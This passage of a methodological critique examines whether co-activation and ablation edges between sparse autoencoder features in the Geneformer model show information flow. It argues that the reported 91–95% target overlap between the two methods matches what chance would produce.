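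Features that back each other up, however, would produce a ratio above one. In the example of the two sufficient features, each separate effect is zero and the combined effect is large, so the ratio is far above one. Kendiukhov found a combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects for only 7 of 5,000 targets, so backup among the tested features doesn't seem to have hidden much from single ablations in these triplets. This test would not detect backups elsewhere in the layer.

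Ratios below one have simpler explanations. An activation can't fall below zero, so if two ablations each remove 60% of a target's activation, together they can't remove 120%. Features may also overlap in what they contribute to a target. The one triplet that crossed pathways, combining DNA damage response with mitosis, had a ratio of 0.56, so the result may have little to do with features sharing a pathway.

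The way $d$ works could explain the numbers too. Suppose that two ablations have effects that add exactly, each with mean change $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the changes vary independently across cells. The combined change has a mean of $2m$ but a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The ratio of the combined $d$ to the sum of the separate ones is then

$$\frac{2m/(\sqrt{2}\,s)}{2m/s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

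With three ablations it is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. These values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. If Kendiukhov calculated his ratios from $d$, as he did for the edges, features with no redundancy could produce them. The objection doesn't apply if he used the raw changes in activation.

### Total and direct effects

The change in a target after an ablation is the total effect of the source, which includes every path between them.

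In one of his experiments on K562 cells, Kendiukhov finds that a DNA damage feature at layer 0 supports another at layer 5 ($d = -3.84$), which in turn supports a cell-division feature at layer 17 ($d = -2.66$). Ablating the layer-0 feature also lowers the layer-17 feature ($d = -2.30$). He calls this last edge a "skip connection" that bypasses the intermediate layer. But ablating the layer-0 feature would lower the layer-17 feature even if the effect passed entirely through layer 5. To find out whether there is a separate path, he would have to ablate the layer-0 feature while holding the layer-5 feature at its clean value. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do separate direct effects from indirect ones, but only in their stand-in model.

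A layer-0 feature that affects one feature at layer 1 may, through it, change hundreds of others in later layers, and each of these changes counts as an edge from the layer-0 feature. The 8,028 edges of the most connected source, which Kendiukhov labels "Golgi organization", could therefore result from far fewer direct effects.

Some edges may also involve very little computation. A feature for DNA metabolism at layer 5 supports features with the same label at layers 6 and 10, and Kendiukhov describes the relationship as self-reinforcing. But the residual stream carries the layer-5 direction forward, so the later SAEs may be detecting what is left of it. In that case, information passes from source to target, but Geneformer may not have processed it along the way.

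An ablation edge also shows causation only within the network. Kendiukhov compared his edges with an experiment that reduced the expression of individual genes in K562 cells. The sign of the edge matched the direction of the real change in 56.4% of 282,250 gene pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The effect sizes had a correlation of 0.038. An edge from DNA repair to cell division can be a real dependency in Geneformer without being evidence of what a cell would do.

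### Replacing a feature with zero

Zero is only one replacement value. *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* also lists mean ablation, which substitutes the feature's average activation, and resample ablation, which substitutes its activation from another input. All three are interventions because they force the feature to take a value, but each measures the effect of a different change.

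Zero can be an unusual value for a sparse feature on a particular gene, even though the average Geneformer feature is zero at over 99% of positions and has an overall mean close to zero. For example, if a feature is active on ribosomal genes in every cell, setting it to zero gives the later layers a ribosomal gene without its usual feature, a combination that may never have occurred in training. The later SAEs were also trained only on normal activations, so they may represent such an input badly. Some targets might then change because the input is strange, and they could respond the same way to many other disturbances of the same size. Ablating matched random features can check for this.

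Zeroing a feature also removes the part of its activation that never varies. If the ribosomal feature has nearly the same activation in every cell, it carries almost no information about which cell the model is processing. A target may still depend on it as a constant input, in which case zeroing it would lower the target's activation and produce a strong causal edge that carries very little information. Replacing the activation with its average for the same gene would remove only the differences between cells, which is closer to a test of information flow. Resampling it from the same gene in another cell would do something similar and keep the values realistic.

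### Targets near the TopK cutoff

In a TopK SAE, an ablation can also change a target feature's activation without changing its score. Suppose the lowest of the 32 active features at some position has a score of 2.010, and the highest inactive feature has 1.995. An ablation lowers the first score to 1.990 and leaves the second unchanged. The first feature drops out, so its activation falls from 2.010 to zero, and the second takes its place, rising from zero to 1.995. A change of 0.02 in one score has changed two activations by about a hundred times as much. The ablated feature appears to support the first feature and suppress the second, although it had no effect on the second feature's score.

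In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed individual features in five pairs of public TopK SAEs, each pair covering two adjacent layers of a small Pythia model. The ablation changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the total change, measured by squared size. A typical switching feature's activation changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

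Li also tested a pair of SAEs that keep every positive score instead of a fixed number of scores. Ablations still moved at least one feature across zero in 69% of cases, but these features accounted for only 5% of the change. A feature that crosses zero starts from a very small activation, whereas the activation of a feature that crosses a TopK cutoff jumps between zero and the cutoff.

Gradient-based estimates of causal edges are particularly vulnerable to this because they assume that the same features stay active. For the Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4, the typical error was 74% of the size of the true change. When Li used the predicted scores to reselect the active features, the error fell to 12%. Kendiukhov avoids this error by rerunning the network and encoding the result, but his measurements still include the jumps.

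Most of the switching may have little effect on the network. At the same two layers, Li measured how ablations changed the model's preference for the correct verb form, and features that switched on accounted for only 8% of that change. The jumps are partly a product of the SAE. When it swaps one feature for another, its reconstruction changes by more than the network's activations do, and an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess.

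We can't apply these percentages directly to Geneformer. Li studied single positions and adjacent layers in language models, while Kendiukhov combines many positions and cells over as many as 17 layers. Switches in both directions would partly cancel in his averages, and the consistency rule would remove many of the irregular ones. But if a target's score is often just above the cutoff, a very small disturbance could make it lose its place in most cells, which would produce a supporting edge. Likewise, some suppressing edges may come from features moving into places that others have left, whereas Kendiukhov attributes these edges to the source no longer suppressing the target. Recording each target's score before the TopK step would show which edges involve a substantial change in the score itself.

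## When co-activation indicates information flow and when it does not

Whether PMI or an ablation can show that information flows from one feature to another depends on what we mean by "flows". In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) found that neuroscientists use "information flow" in two main senses. In the first, information flows whenever one part of the brain drives another, whatever it transmits. In the second, researchers try to follow the path that information about a particular variable, which Venkatesh et al. call the message, takes through the system.

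The natural message for an edge in a feature circuit to carry is the source feature's activation. Information flows from source to target if the network computes the target partly from the source, and the target's activation varies with the source's as a result. This requires a path between them and a signal on that path that varies across inputs, because a constant carries no information.

### Three candidate definitions

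Two features that respond to the same token are statistically dependent even if the network never uses one to compute the other. Researchers can detect this dependence from stored activations, because any PMI other than zero implies it. Defining information flow as dependence, meaning that the mutual information of source and target is above zero, would include these features because it ignores the path between them.

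We could instead require the target to change when we force the source to take a different value. Such a change shows that there is a path from source to target, but not that information normally passes along it. A source that has the same activation on every input carries no information about the input, yet ablating it can still have a large effect on the target.

Venkatesh and colleagues propose a third definition, for systems in which nodes send values to each other in discrete steps, as the layers of a neural network do. Suppose the message $M$ and another variable $Z$ are independent fair coin flips. One node sends the exclusive-or $M \oplus Z$, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and another node sends $Z$. A third node receives both values and recovers $M$. Neither value alone depends on $M$, so if flow were just dependence, the information about $M$ would vanish at this step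 and reappear at the next.

They therefore say that an edge $E$ carries information about $M$ if there is some set $\mathcal{E}'$ of other edges at the same step (possibly an empty one) for which

$$I\big(M;\,X(E)\,\big|\,X(\mathcal{E}')\big) > 0$$

where $X(E)$ is the value sent along $E$. In the example, $M \oplus Z$ counts because it determines $M$ once we know $Z$. Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on the message, an unbroken path of such edges leads to it from the nodes where the message entered.

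The definition also counts the edge that carries $Z$, even though $Z$ was generated independently of $M$. Because $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ have the same statistical relationship to $M$, a purely observational measure, which uses only the transmitted values, cannot count one edge and leave out the other.

It would be hard to apply this definition to SAE features. Each layer of Geneformer has about 4,600 of them, so there are around $2^{4600}$ sets to condition on. The proof also assumes that researchers observe every transmission, but the dictionary misses nearly a fifth of the variance in Geneformer's residual stream. Finally, the path can start at any node whose output depends on the message at the first step. If the message is the activation of one layer-0 feature, and a second layer-0 feature is always active with it, the path to a later target might start at the second feature.

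### Whether observed flow predicts the effect of an intervention

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, compared this kind of flow with the results of actual interventions. They first give two counterexamples to any general rule linking the two. In the first, a neuron can carry a lot of information about the message but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. In the second, a neuron can carry no information about the message but control whether another neuron passes the message on, so removing it changes how the output depends on the message.

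They then trained small classifiers on data with a label to predict and a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not affect the prediction. They removed one edge at a time and measured the change in the output's accuracy and in its dependence on the protected attribute, which they call bias. In networks with three hidden neurons, removing edges with larger flows tended to cause larger drops, but a straight line explained only a modest share of the variance. In a network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on handwritten digits, the fit was very poor and the correlations were low. They suggest that a single edge rarely matters much in a network of that size, which is far smaller than Geneformer.

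Their results do support using flow to choose which parts of a small network to edit. When they gradually weakened the parts with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow, bias in the synthetic task fell by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 2.

However, we should expect PMI to do worse than their measure, because PMI between two features contains no information about how the network is wired. Their measure includes this information because it scores an edge by multiplying the flow at a neuron by the size of the edge's weight.

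### From co-activation to flow, premise by premise

The argument that a co-activation edge shows information flow has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The source and target are active together more often than they would be if they were independent.
2. The excess is too large to be a sampling accident, so something must explain it.
3. The source is in an earlier layer, so the target can't have affected the source.
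4. Therefore, the network computes the target from the source.

PMI measures the first premise directly. The second is a safe assumption for two Geneformer features of average frequency, but less safe for rare ones. The third is certain because a transformer's layers run in order.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because layer order rules out only an effect of the target on the source, and two features can become dependent in other ways. The argument also needs the premise that only the source's effect on the target explains the co-activation. Co-activation counts can't support this premise if other causes would produce the same counts.

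Even the weaker claim that co-activation makes flow more likely depends on how often pairs of features with no flow between them have an equally high PMI. If most such pairs do, a high PMI is only weak evidence of flow.

The table lists seven constructed cases, each with one source feature and one target feature. In each of the first four, the two features are active at the same 1% of positions.

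| Case | PMI | Average effect of ablating the source | Does the target depend on the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input | 6.64 | None | No |
| Persisting content | 6.64 | Target falls | Yes, but the network may compute nothing new |
| Split concept, unused part | 6.64 | None | No |
| Two sufficient copies | 6.64 | None | Yes, jointly with the other copy |
| Always-active source | 0 | Can be large | Yes |
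| Suppressing source | −0.93 | Target rises | Yes |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | None | Yes |

### High PMI without a computed edge

Suppose a token appears at 1% of positions and two features are active at exactly those positions. Their PMI is 6.64, the maximum for features that are active that often. Now suppose the network computes the later feature from the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. That vector is still in the residual stream, so ablating the earlier feature leaves the later one unchanged, and the co-activation is due entirely to the shared input.

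The common-input case requires some of the stream's information about the token to be outside the source feature, either in other features or in the SAE's reconstruction error. An SAE might instead merge the embedding and whatever layer 0 adds to it into one feature, since the two always occur together. Ablating that feature would remove both, and the target's activation would fall.

The next explanation is persistence, where the residual stream carries a direction unchanged from layer 0 to layer 5 and both features detect it. Both methods then give an edge between them, although the network hasn't used the information to compute anything new.

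Kendiukhov's two studies of Geneformer differ on whether information is rebuilt at each layer or carried forward. In the atlas, Kendiukhov concludes that features carrying biological content are rebuilt at every layer. Few layer-0 features have a close match in later layers, and among the 1.8% that persisted for four layers or more, just 3.7% had a biological annotation, compared with 59.6% of the rest. In the circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov infers from the effects of ablations on distant layers that the model propagates and transforms information rather than re-deriving it at each layer.

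Neither result settles the question. Content can persist even if two separately trained SAEs divide it up differently, and an ablation at layer 0 would affect layer 17 whether the content stayed in the stream or each layer rebuilt it from the one before. A cheap calculation would help. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change that the ablation makes at layer 0, we can add the same $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the stored clean activations at layer 5 and encode the result:

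$$\mathbf{h}_5 + \boldsymbol{\delta}$$

This is what layer 5 would look like if the layers in between had not responded to the ablation. If the target falls by as much as in the real ablation, persistence is enough to explain the edge. The result would be approximate for Geneformer, because its BERT-style layers also rescale the stream after each addition.

Dictionaries can also create edges by splitting one concept into several features. Suppose two layer-0 features are both active whenever a ribosomal gene appears, and each represents part of the network's direction for these genes. If layer 5 computes its ribosomal feature from only one of those parts, both layer-0 features have the same high PMI with that feature, but only one affects it.

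Splitting can inflate the number of edges as well. Take a concept that is present at 1% of positions. The layer-0 SAE splits it into four features, each active at a quarter of those positions, and the layer-5 SAE splits it into four along an unrelated line. Each of the 16 pairs is active together at a sixteenth of the concept's positions, so its PMI is

$$\log_2 \frac{0.01/16}{0.0025 \times 0.0025} = \log_2 100 \approx 6.64$$

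One concept present at two layers has become 16 strong co-activation edges.

Features with similar labels don't always have similar roles, either. In the atlas, Kendiukhov ablated two layer-11 features that he labels "Mitotic Spindle Microtubules" and measured the change in Geneformer's output scores for the matching genes. Ablating one lowered the scores by 2.8 on average, while ablating the other raised them by 0.67.

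Finally, two layer-0 features might mark the same token, with either one enough to activate the target. Both have a PMI of 6.64 with the target, but ablating one at a time does not reveal their influence because the other still activates the target.

For either feature alone, the PMI and the ablation result are identical to those for common input, where the source has no influence. We need to ablate both features together to tell the two cases apart. Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) describe a related problem with regression. If two nodes send the same value to a third, a regression gives each a weight of one half, even if the third node uses only one of them. They conclude that intervening may be the only way to identify such cases.

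### Flow without high PMI

If a source is active at every position, then $P(i) = 1$ and $P(i,j) = P(j)$, so its PMI with any target is zero, even if its activation value carries information. For example, suppose the target is active exactly when the source's activation is above 5. The source then completely determines whether the target is active, but the PMI is still zero because it depends only on whether the source is active, not on how strongly.

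Less extreme cases have the same problem. The frequency of the more common feature limits a pair's PMI, so a source active at an eighth of positions or more can never have a PMI above 3. The atlas could not classify it as an "information highway", whatever its effect on later layers.

Sources that suppress their targets tend to have low or negative scores. Suppose a source is active at 10% of positions and, where it is active, halves the target's activation rate from 2% to 1%. The target is then active at 1.9% of positions overall, and the PMI is $\log_2(0.01/0.019) \approx -0.93$. A graph that keeps only pairs above a positive threshold leaves this edge out. If the source suppresses the target completely, the two are never active together and the PMI is minus infinity.

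A source that suppresses its target can also have a high PMI with it. Suppose the same token activates both features, and the source lowers the target's activation from 5 to 3 without switching it off. If the token is present at 1% of positions, their PMI is 6.64, but ablating the source raises the target's activation. So we can't infer the sign of the effect from the sign of the PMI.

PMI and the average ablation effect can both miss an exclusive-or dependence. Suppose two sources are each active at half of all positions, independently of each other, and the target is active when exactly one of them is. The target is then active at half of all positions and at half of the positions where the first source is active, so the PMI is zero. Ablating the first source changes the target at every position where that source was active, but half of these changes switch the target on and half switch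 it off, so the average change is also zero. The average absolute change would reveal the effect.

This exact cancellation is unlikely for sparse features. If both sources are active at a share $p$ of positions, the PMI between one of them and the target is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(1-p)}{p \times 2p(1-p)} = \log_2 \frac{1}{2p}$$

which is zero only if $p$ is one half. Geneformer's average feature is active at one position in 144, and at that frequency the PMI is 6.17. The two sources are almost never active together, so the target is active nearly whenever either source is, and ablating one source roughly halves how often the target is active. Both methods would find the edge. A more realistic worry is a source that raises a target in some contexts and lowers it in others, because its average effect can still be close to zero.

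Sparsity can also make a low PMI informative. If an active source always switches on a target, their PMI is $\log_2(1/P(j))$, where $P(j)$ is the target's frequency. For a target of average frequency in Geneformer, this is about 7.2. A PMI near zero therefore rules out that the source is enough to activate that target by itself, but the source may still change how strongly the target activates or be one of many small contributors.

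### Gene identity as a common input

Gene identity may be a common input to the features in Geneformer's cross-layer PMI graphs. Kendiukhov doesn't raise this possibility, but it follows from his method, which counts two features as co-active only when they are active at the same gene in the same cell. Gene identity enters the network before layer 0, and any later layer can use it.

We can work out how much PMI this could produce. The average cell in his data has 2,028 genes. If a feature is active at one position in 144, that comes to about 14 genes per cell. Imagine an extreme case in which every cell contains the same 2,028 genes and each feature is active on its own fixed set of 14, whatever the state of the cell. The PMI between a layer-0 feature and a layer-5 feature then depends only on how many genes their sets share:

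| Genes shared, out of 14 | PMI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Minus infinity |
| 1 | 3.37 |
| 2 | 4.37 |
| 5 | 5.69 |
| 10 | 6.69 |
| 14 | 7.18 |

A single shared gene is enough to pass the atlas's threshold of 3. If each layer-5 feature had a random set of 14 genes, about 420 of the 4,576 live features would share at least one gene with any given source. Every source would then count as an information highway, even though layer 5 had computed nothing from any of them.

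The mean maximum PMI in the atlas is between 6.61 and 6.79, which corresponds to two features sharing about 10 of 14 genes. Random sets would rarely overlap that much, but both layers have features for groups of related genes, such as those involved in cell division. Two such features could easily share 10 genes without either affecting the other.

Real features also vary from cell to cell, so gene identity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be a large part, because the cells in this analysis are all unperturbed and from one cell line, and probably differ from each other much less than genes do. Comparing the same gene across cells would remove this common input. If the target is active at a gene more often in cells where the source is also active at that gene, gene identity can't be the reason. Cell state could still explain it, because a dividing cell might activate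 both features independently.

### From the model to the cell

An ablation can rule out common input as the explanation for an edge inside Geneformer, but it doesn't show that the edge describes a cause in a real cell. Geneformer learned to predict hidden genes from the other genes in the same cell, and for that task an effect is as useful a clue as a cause. If a regulator raises the expression of ten genes, Geneformer can predict the genes from the regulator or the regulator from the genes. It could therefore contain an edge that is causal inside the model but runs in the opposite direction from causation in the cell.

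In the circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov measured effects only in layers after the source, so every edge in the graph runs from an earlier layer to a later one. The layer order of the 300 edges he found from DNA damage features to cell cycle features is therefore not evidence for his conclusion that the layers reproduce the biological order, in which a cell detects damage and then stops dividing. A better test would compare the number and strength of these edges with those running from cell cycle features to DNA damage features.

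Kendiukhov tested feature edges more directly by comparing predictions based on them with the experiment that reduced, or knocked down, the expression of individual genes. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of gene pairs, and for 57.3% of those on which Geneformer and scGPT agreed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured sizes was 0.038. To make the predictions, he paired the top 10 genes of each source feature with the top 10 of its target and kept the pairs supported by at least two edges or by one very strong edge. This left 975,369 predictions, and he could check under a third of them.

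Even 56.4% may overstate the agreement, because 50% is the right baseline only if increases and decreases are equally common among the predictions or among the measured changes. About 80% of the edges in the main Geneformer graph predict a decrease. Suppose that 80% of the gene predictions do too, and that 60% of the measured changes are decreases. Pairing predictions and measurements at random would then give the right direction in

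$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

of cases. Kendiukhov doesn't report these shares, so we can't tell how much of the 6.4-point advantage is real. Shuffling the predictions among gene pairs would give the proper baseline.

He also tested whether the genes that responded to each source gene's knockdown were overrepresented among that gene's predicted targets. They were for 36 of the 599 source genes, at $p < 0.05$ with no correction for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce up to about 30.

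Another test in the atlas doesn't use edges. Kendiukhov ran cells with a known knockdown through Geneformer and recorded which layer-11 features changed. Of 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, so Geneformer's features respond to the perturbations. For the 48 knockdowns of transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, he checked whether the changed features represented the factor's known targets, and they did for only 3.

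When Kendiukhov repeated the test with SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues, the number rose to 5, but none of the original 3 were among them, which suggests that many of the hits are noise. He concludes that Geneformer represents which genes are expressed together, but very little about which genes regulate which. The results fit that conclusion, although the test could also have missed real regulatory information because he used only 20 cells per knockdown, an average of 2.54 features responded, and the database of known targets is incomplete.

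## What a 91–95% overlap in downstream targets shows

In his circuit-tracing study, Kendiukhov compares the two kinds of edge directly. He had both for three pairs of Geneformer layers. For each pair, he took the causal targets, meaning later-layer features with at least one incoming causal edge, and checked how many were also PMI targets, meaning features with at least one incoming co-activation edge:

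$$\text{target overlap} = \frac{|\,\text{causal targets} \cap \text{PMI targets}\,|}{|\,\text{causal targets}\,|}$$

| Layers | PMI targets | Causal targets | Target overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 1,113 | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 996 | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 881 | 91.7% |

This formula doesn't include the source features. He had selected them differently for the two methods, and none appeared in both groups.

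He concludes that the overlap "validates both methods". In his view, co-activation captures information flow rather than noise, and ablation adds the direction, size and sign of each effect. He repeats the claim in his discussion as one of several principles for interpreting biological models.

### Why the overlap looks convincing

The argument for this conclusion is reasonable. The ablated sources were the 30 features per layer with the richest biological annotation, while the PMI sources were chosen by how often they co-activate. The two groups are disjoint, so the overlap in targets can't come from studying the same sources twice.

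The two methods also have different weaknesses. Common input can mislead PMI but not ablation, while ablation can push the network into states it never normally reaches. Since they still identify nearly the same downstream features, those features probably do receive information from earlier layers. If the co-activation edges were mostly noise, ablation, which doesn't use the co-activation counts, would be unlikely to identify the same features more than 90% of the time.

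But this last step assumes that 90% is a lot. Whether it is depends on how many features were PMI targets to begin with.

### The overlap expected by chance

According to Kendiukhov's atlas, layer 5 has 4,576 live features (those active at least once in a held-out sample of 100,000 positions). The 4,101 PMI targets are 89.6% of them. If we drew 1,113 live features at random, we would therefore expect 89.6% of the draw to be PMI targets, compared with the published overlap of 90.6%.

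Kendiukhov doesn't report this chance level, but it follows by arithmetic from the tables in his two papers. Let $N$ be the number of live features in the target layer, $K$ the number of PMI targets and $n$ the number of causal targets. If the causal targets were a random draw from the live features, the number shared with the PMI targets would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. Its mean and variance are

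$$\mu = \frac{nK}{N}, \qquad \sigma^2 = n\,\frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

For layers 0 to 5, the mean is 1,113 × 4,101 / 4,576 ≈ 997.5 shared features, and the standard deviation is about 8.9. An overlap of 90.6% means that 1,008 features were shared, since no other whole number rounds to that percentage. The $z$-score, or number of standard deviations above the mean, is therefore $(1{,}008 - 997.5)/8.9 \approx 1.2$. About 95% of random draws have a $z$-score between −2 and 2.

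| | Layers 0 to 5 | Layers 5 to 11 | Layers 11 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live features in the target layer | 4,576 | 4,598 | 4,580 |
| Share that are PMI targets (chance level) | 89.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Published overlap | 90.6% | 94.8% | 91.7% |
| Shared targets expected by chance | 997.5 | 946.4 | 808.9 |
| Shared targets observed | 1,008 | 944 | 808 |
| Standard deviation | 8.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
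| $z$ | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Two of the three overlaps are slightly below chance. Across all three layer pairs, 2,760 of the 2,990 causal targets are also PMI targets, compared with 2,753 expected by chance. The excess is 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Chance also accounts for the differences between the layer pairs. The overlap is highest for layers 5 to 11 because the PMI targets there cover the largest share of the layer.

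The pool of 4,576 eligible features leaves out those that count as dead in the atlas, but some of these do fire occasionally. According to a caption in the atlas, some dead features still have gene lists from the full training data. Using all 4,608 features in the dictionary instead lowers the chance level slightly, and the three $z$-scores become 1.9, −0.1 and 0.5. The first is now close to the conventional cutoff of 2, but the overlap is still only 1.6 points above chance. The larger pool also makes the overlap look further above chance than it should, because a feature that never fires can't be a target of either kind, and including it creates some agreement automatically.

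The hypergeometric formula treats the causal targets as separate draws, but features that respond to the same genes probably gain and lose edges together. That would make the overlap vary more by chance than the formula assumes, so even a $z$ of 1.9 would be less surprising than it looks.

Kendiukhov did calculate a chance level for another result in the same study. He found 1,142 pairs of biological processes with causal edges between them in both Geneformer and scGPT. When he shuffled the labels 1,000 times, he got an average of 107.3 such pairs, so the real number was 10.6 times the chance level. The same ratio for the target overlap is 1.01 for the first pair of layers and 1.00 for the other two. He doesn't return to the comparison in his later map of layer 5.

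### Being a PMI target doesn't predict being a causal target

The overlap formula divides the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set, so it can give the impression that the causal targets are "nearly the same features" as the PMI targets, as Kendiukhov describes them. At layer 5, nearly all the causal targets are PMI targets, but 3,093 of the 4,101 PMI targets are not causal targets. The shared features make up 24% of the features in the two sets combined at layer 5, 21% at layer 11 and 19% at layer 17.

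A fairer way to look at it is to ask whether PMI targets are causal targets more often than other features are.

| Share that are causal targets | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among PMI targets | 24.6% (1,008 of 4,101) | 21.6% (944 of 4,369) | 19.2% (808 of 4,205) |
| Among other live features | 22.1% (105 of 475) | 22.7% (52 of 229) | 19.5% (73 of 375) |

A layer-11 feature with a co-activation edge in this comparison was about as likely to respond to one of the ablations as a feature without one. We could not distinguish any difference from chance.

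A medical test that is positive for 95% of patients with a disease doesn't help diagnose it if the test is also positive for 95% of healthy people. The target overlap is equivalent to the first of these figures. Among causal targets, 94.8% were PMI targets, but so were 95.1% of the live layer-11 features that were not causal targets (3,425 of 3,602).

The analogy is imperfect, because "not a causal target" only means that none of the 30 ablated sources had a recorded edge to the feature. Many of these features probably respond to sources that Kendiukhov didn't ablate. But this is also a reason to doubt that target sets are the right thing to compare.

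### Why target sets fill up

A feature counts as a PMI target if it has an edge from any source. With thousands of sources, or even a hundred well-connected ones, few features are likely to have none.

Suppose a graph has $E$ edges and each one lands on one of $T$ targets at random. The chance that a particular target is missed by every edge is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right)^{E} \approx e^{-E/T} = e^{-m}$$

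where $m$ is the average number of edges per target. With one edge per target on average, 37% of targets have none. This falls to 14% with two edges per target, 5% with three and less than 1% with five.

The PMI graph reaches 89.6% of layer 5. Random edges would need to average about 2.3 per target to reach the same share, or some 10,400 edges in all. That is about one in every 2,000 of the roughly 21 million possible feature pairs between layers 0 and 5, so a graph can be very sparse by most standards and still have almost the whole layer among its targets.

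Real edges are concentrated on some targets, so they fill a layer more slowly than random edges would. Between the last pair of layers in scGPT, Kendiukhov reports about 45,000 co-activation edges for 2,048 target features, or 22 per target. If those edges were random, we would expect every target to have at least one. His table gives connectivity figures of 86.6% "upstream" and 62.9% "downstream", but he doesn't define either term, so we can't be sure which describes the targets. On either reading, a substantial share of the features in layer 11 have no edge.

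So we can't use $e^{-m}$ to predict how much of a layer a particular target set will cover. For Geneformer we don't need to, because the published counts already show that the PMI targets cover 90–95% of each layer. The formula only explains why such high coverage is unremarkable.

scGPT would actually have been a better place for the comparison. Kendiukhov ablated scGPT features at layers 0, 4 and 8, which are the same source layers as in his co-activation graphs for that model, and he measured the effects at every later layer. For layers 8 to 11, the chance level would be 63% or 87%, depending on what his connectivity figures mean. A real association between the two target sets would have had more room to show up there than in Geneformer. He reports the target overlap only for Geneformer.

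### Tracing more sources also enlarges the causal set

The causal sets are smaller mainly because Kendiukhov ablated only 30 sources per layer. The probable cap of 50 edges per source at each later layer would also limit each pair of layers to 1,500 edges. The counts of 1,113, 996 and 881 causal targets fit that limit. Without the cap, the causal sets would have been larger, because the layer-0 sources averaged at least 200 significant edges each at layer 5, or around 6,000 in total.

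We can see what happens with more sources from the later map of layer 5. There, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 sources and found 443,381 edges into layer 11, an average of 96 for each live feature. He doesn't report how many different targets these edges reach. Some features may still have none because of the consistency rule. But suppose the edges reach every live feature in the layer. The overlap with the PMI targets would then be

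$$\frac{4{,}369}{4{,}598} = 95.0\%$$

This is the chance level again, and it would be the same whether the co-activation edges were all correct or all wrong. It is also almost identical to the 94.8% he got from 30 sources.

If we instead measured overlap as the share of PMI targets that are also causal targets, the same change would raise it from 21.6% to 100%. The increase would come from running more ablations, with no change in the network.

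### How no source could be shared

Oddly, the two methods share no source feature. Kendiukhov writes in his discussion that PMI "captures the full feature space", and the atlas supports this. He reports there that 4,604 of the 4,608 features at layer 0 have at least one recorded co-activation dependency at layer 5. Only four don't, so at least 26 of the 30 ablated features at layer 0 must have had one.

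The comparison must therefore have used a smaller group of PMI sources, which would fit his remark that he selected them by co-activation frequency. He doesn't give the group's size. If he had picked 100 sources at random in each of the three source layers, the chance of missing all the ablated features would have been about 14%. With 500 in each layer, it would have been about 3 in 100,000. So the group was probably quite small, unless frequently co-activating features are rarely well annotated. An error in matching feature labels between the two datasets would also produce an overlap of exactly zero, so the figure is worth checking.

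The argument about chance holds equally well for a small group of sources, because the chance level depends only on how many targets the group reached. But with a small group, we don't know how many edges the PMI graph in this comparison contained. A hundred sources would have needed about 104 edges each to reach 89.6% of layer 5 at random.

### The same targets are not the same edges

The comparison covered only whether the two methods identify the same downstream targets. The methods could still disagree about which edges exist, which direction each one runs, or how strong it is.

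The 90.6% target overlap implies little about which features affect which. Suppose every edge in the co-activation graph from layer 0 to layer 5 kept its target but got a new source, chosen at random. An edge from a DNA repair feature to a cell-cycle feature might now start at a feature for cholesterol synthesis. The graph would no longer show how features affect one another, but the target overlap would still be 90.6% because the list of targets would be the same.

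Two graphs share an edge only if both connect the same source to the same target. The graphs in Kendiukhov's comparison have no sources in common, so their edge-level agreement is zero by construction. This doesn't count against either method, because there was no source-target pair on which to compare them.

The 91–95% overlap doesn't show whether a particular source's highest-PMI targets are the features that would change if that source were ablated. Anyone who wants to use co-activation instead of ablation needs to know this, because they would pick a source and look up its targets. Knowing that most features in the layer are the target of some source doesn't tell them whether they have the right targets for the one they picked.

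An edge-level comparison would also have a much lower chance level. Within layer 0, for example, 4.2% of pairs have a co-activation edge. If the share between layers were similar, a randomly chosen causal edge would have about a 4% chance of also being a co-activation edge, so even 20% agreement would be well above chance.

The two graphs agree on direction only because the order of the layers fixes it in both. The sign of an effect could differ between them, but the overlap ignores sign. A target with positive PMI counts as a match even if every causal edge into it is suppressing.

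The overlap does not measure agreement on strength. A feature counts as a PMI target whether its PMI is just above the threshold or 11, and a $d$ of 0.51 counts as much as a $d$ of 4. To test agreement on strength, we would need to check whether pairs with a higher PMI tend to have larger ablation effects, which again requires both measurements for the same pairs.

Kendiukhov partly recognises this when he lists directionality, magnitude and sign as things that only ablation provides. But he also calls the two methods "complementary views of the same underlying computational structure". If that structure is a graph of which feature affects which, the target overlap isn't evidence that both methods recover the same graph.

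### What both methods share

The two methods are less independent than they seem, so even an overlap well above chance would not have shown that information flows along the co-activation edges.

Both methods use the same SAEs, so they can only identify targets from the same dictionary. If the SAE at layer 5 has split one concept into several features, the split affects both. The methods also use the same population of cells, since the 200 cells for the ablations are K562 control cells from the dataset that Kendiukhov used to train the SAEs and count co-activations. A layer-5 feature that responds to a gene programme that K562 cells rarely express will rarely activate under either method, so it will tend to be missing from both target sets. This would raise the overlap even if no information flowed along any co-activation edge.

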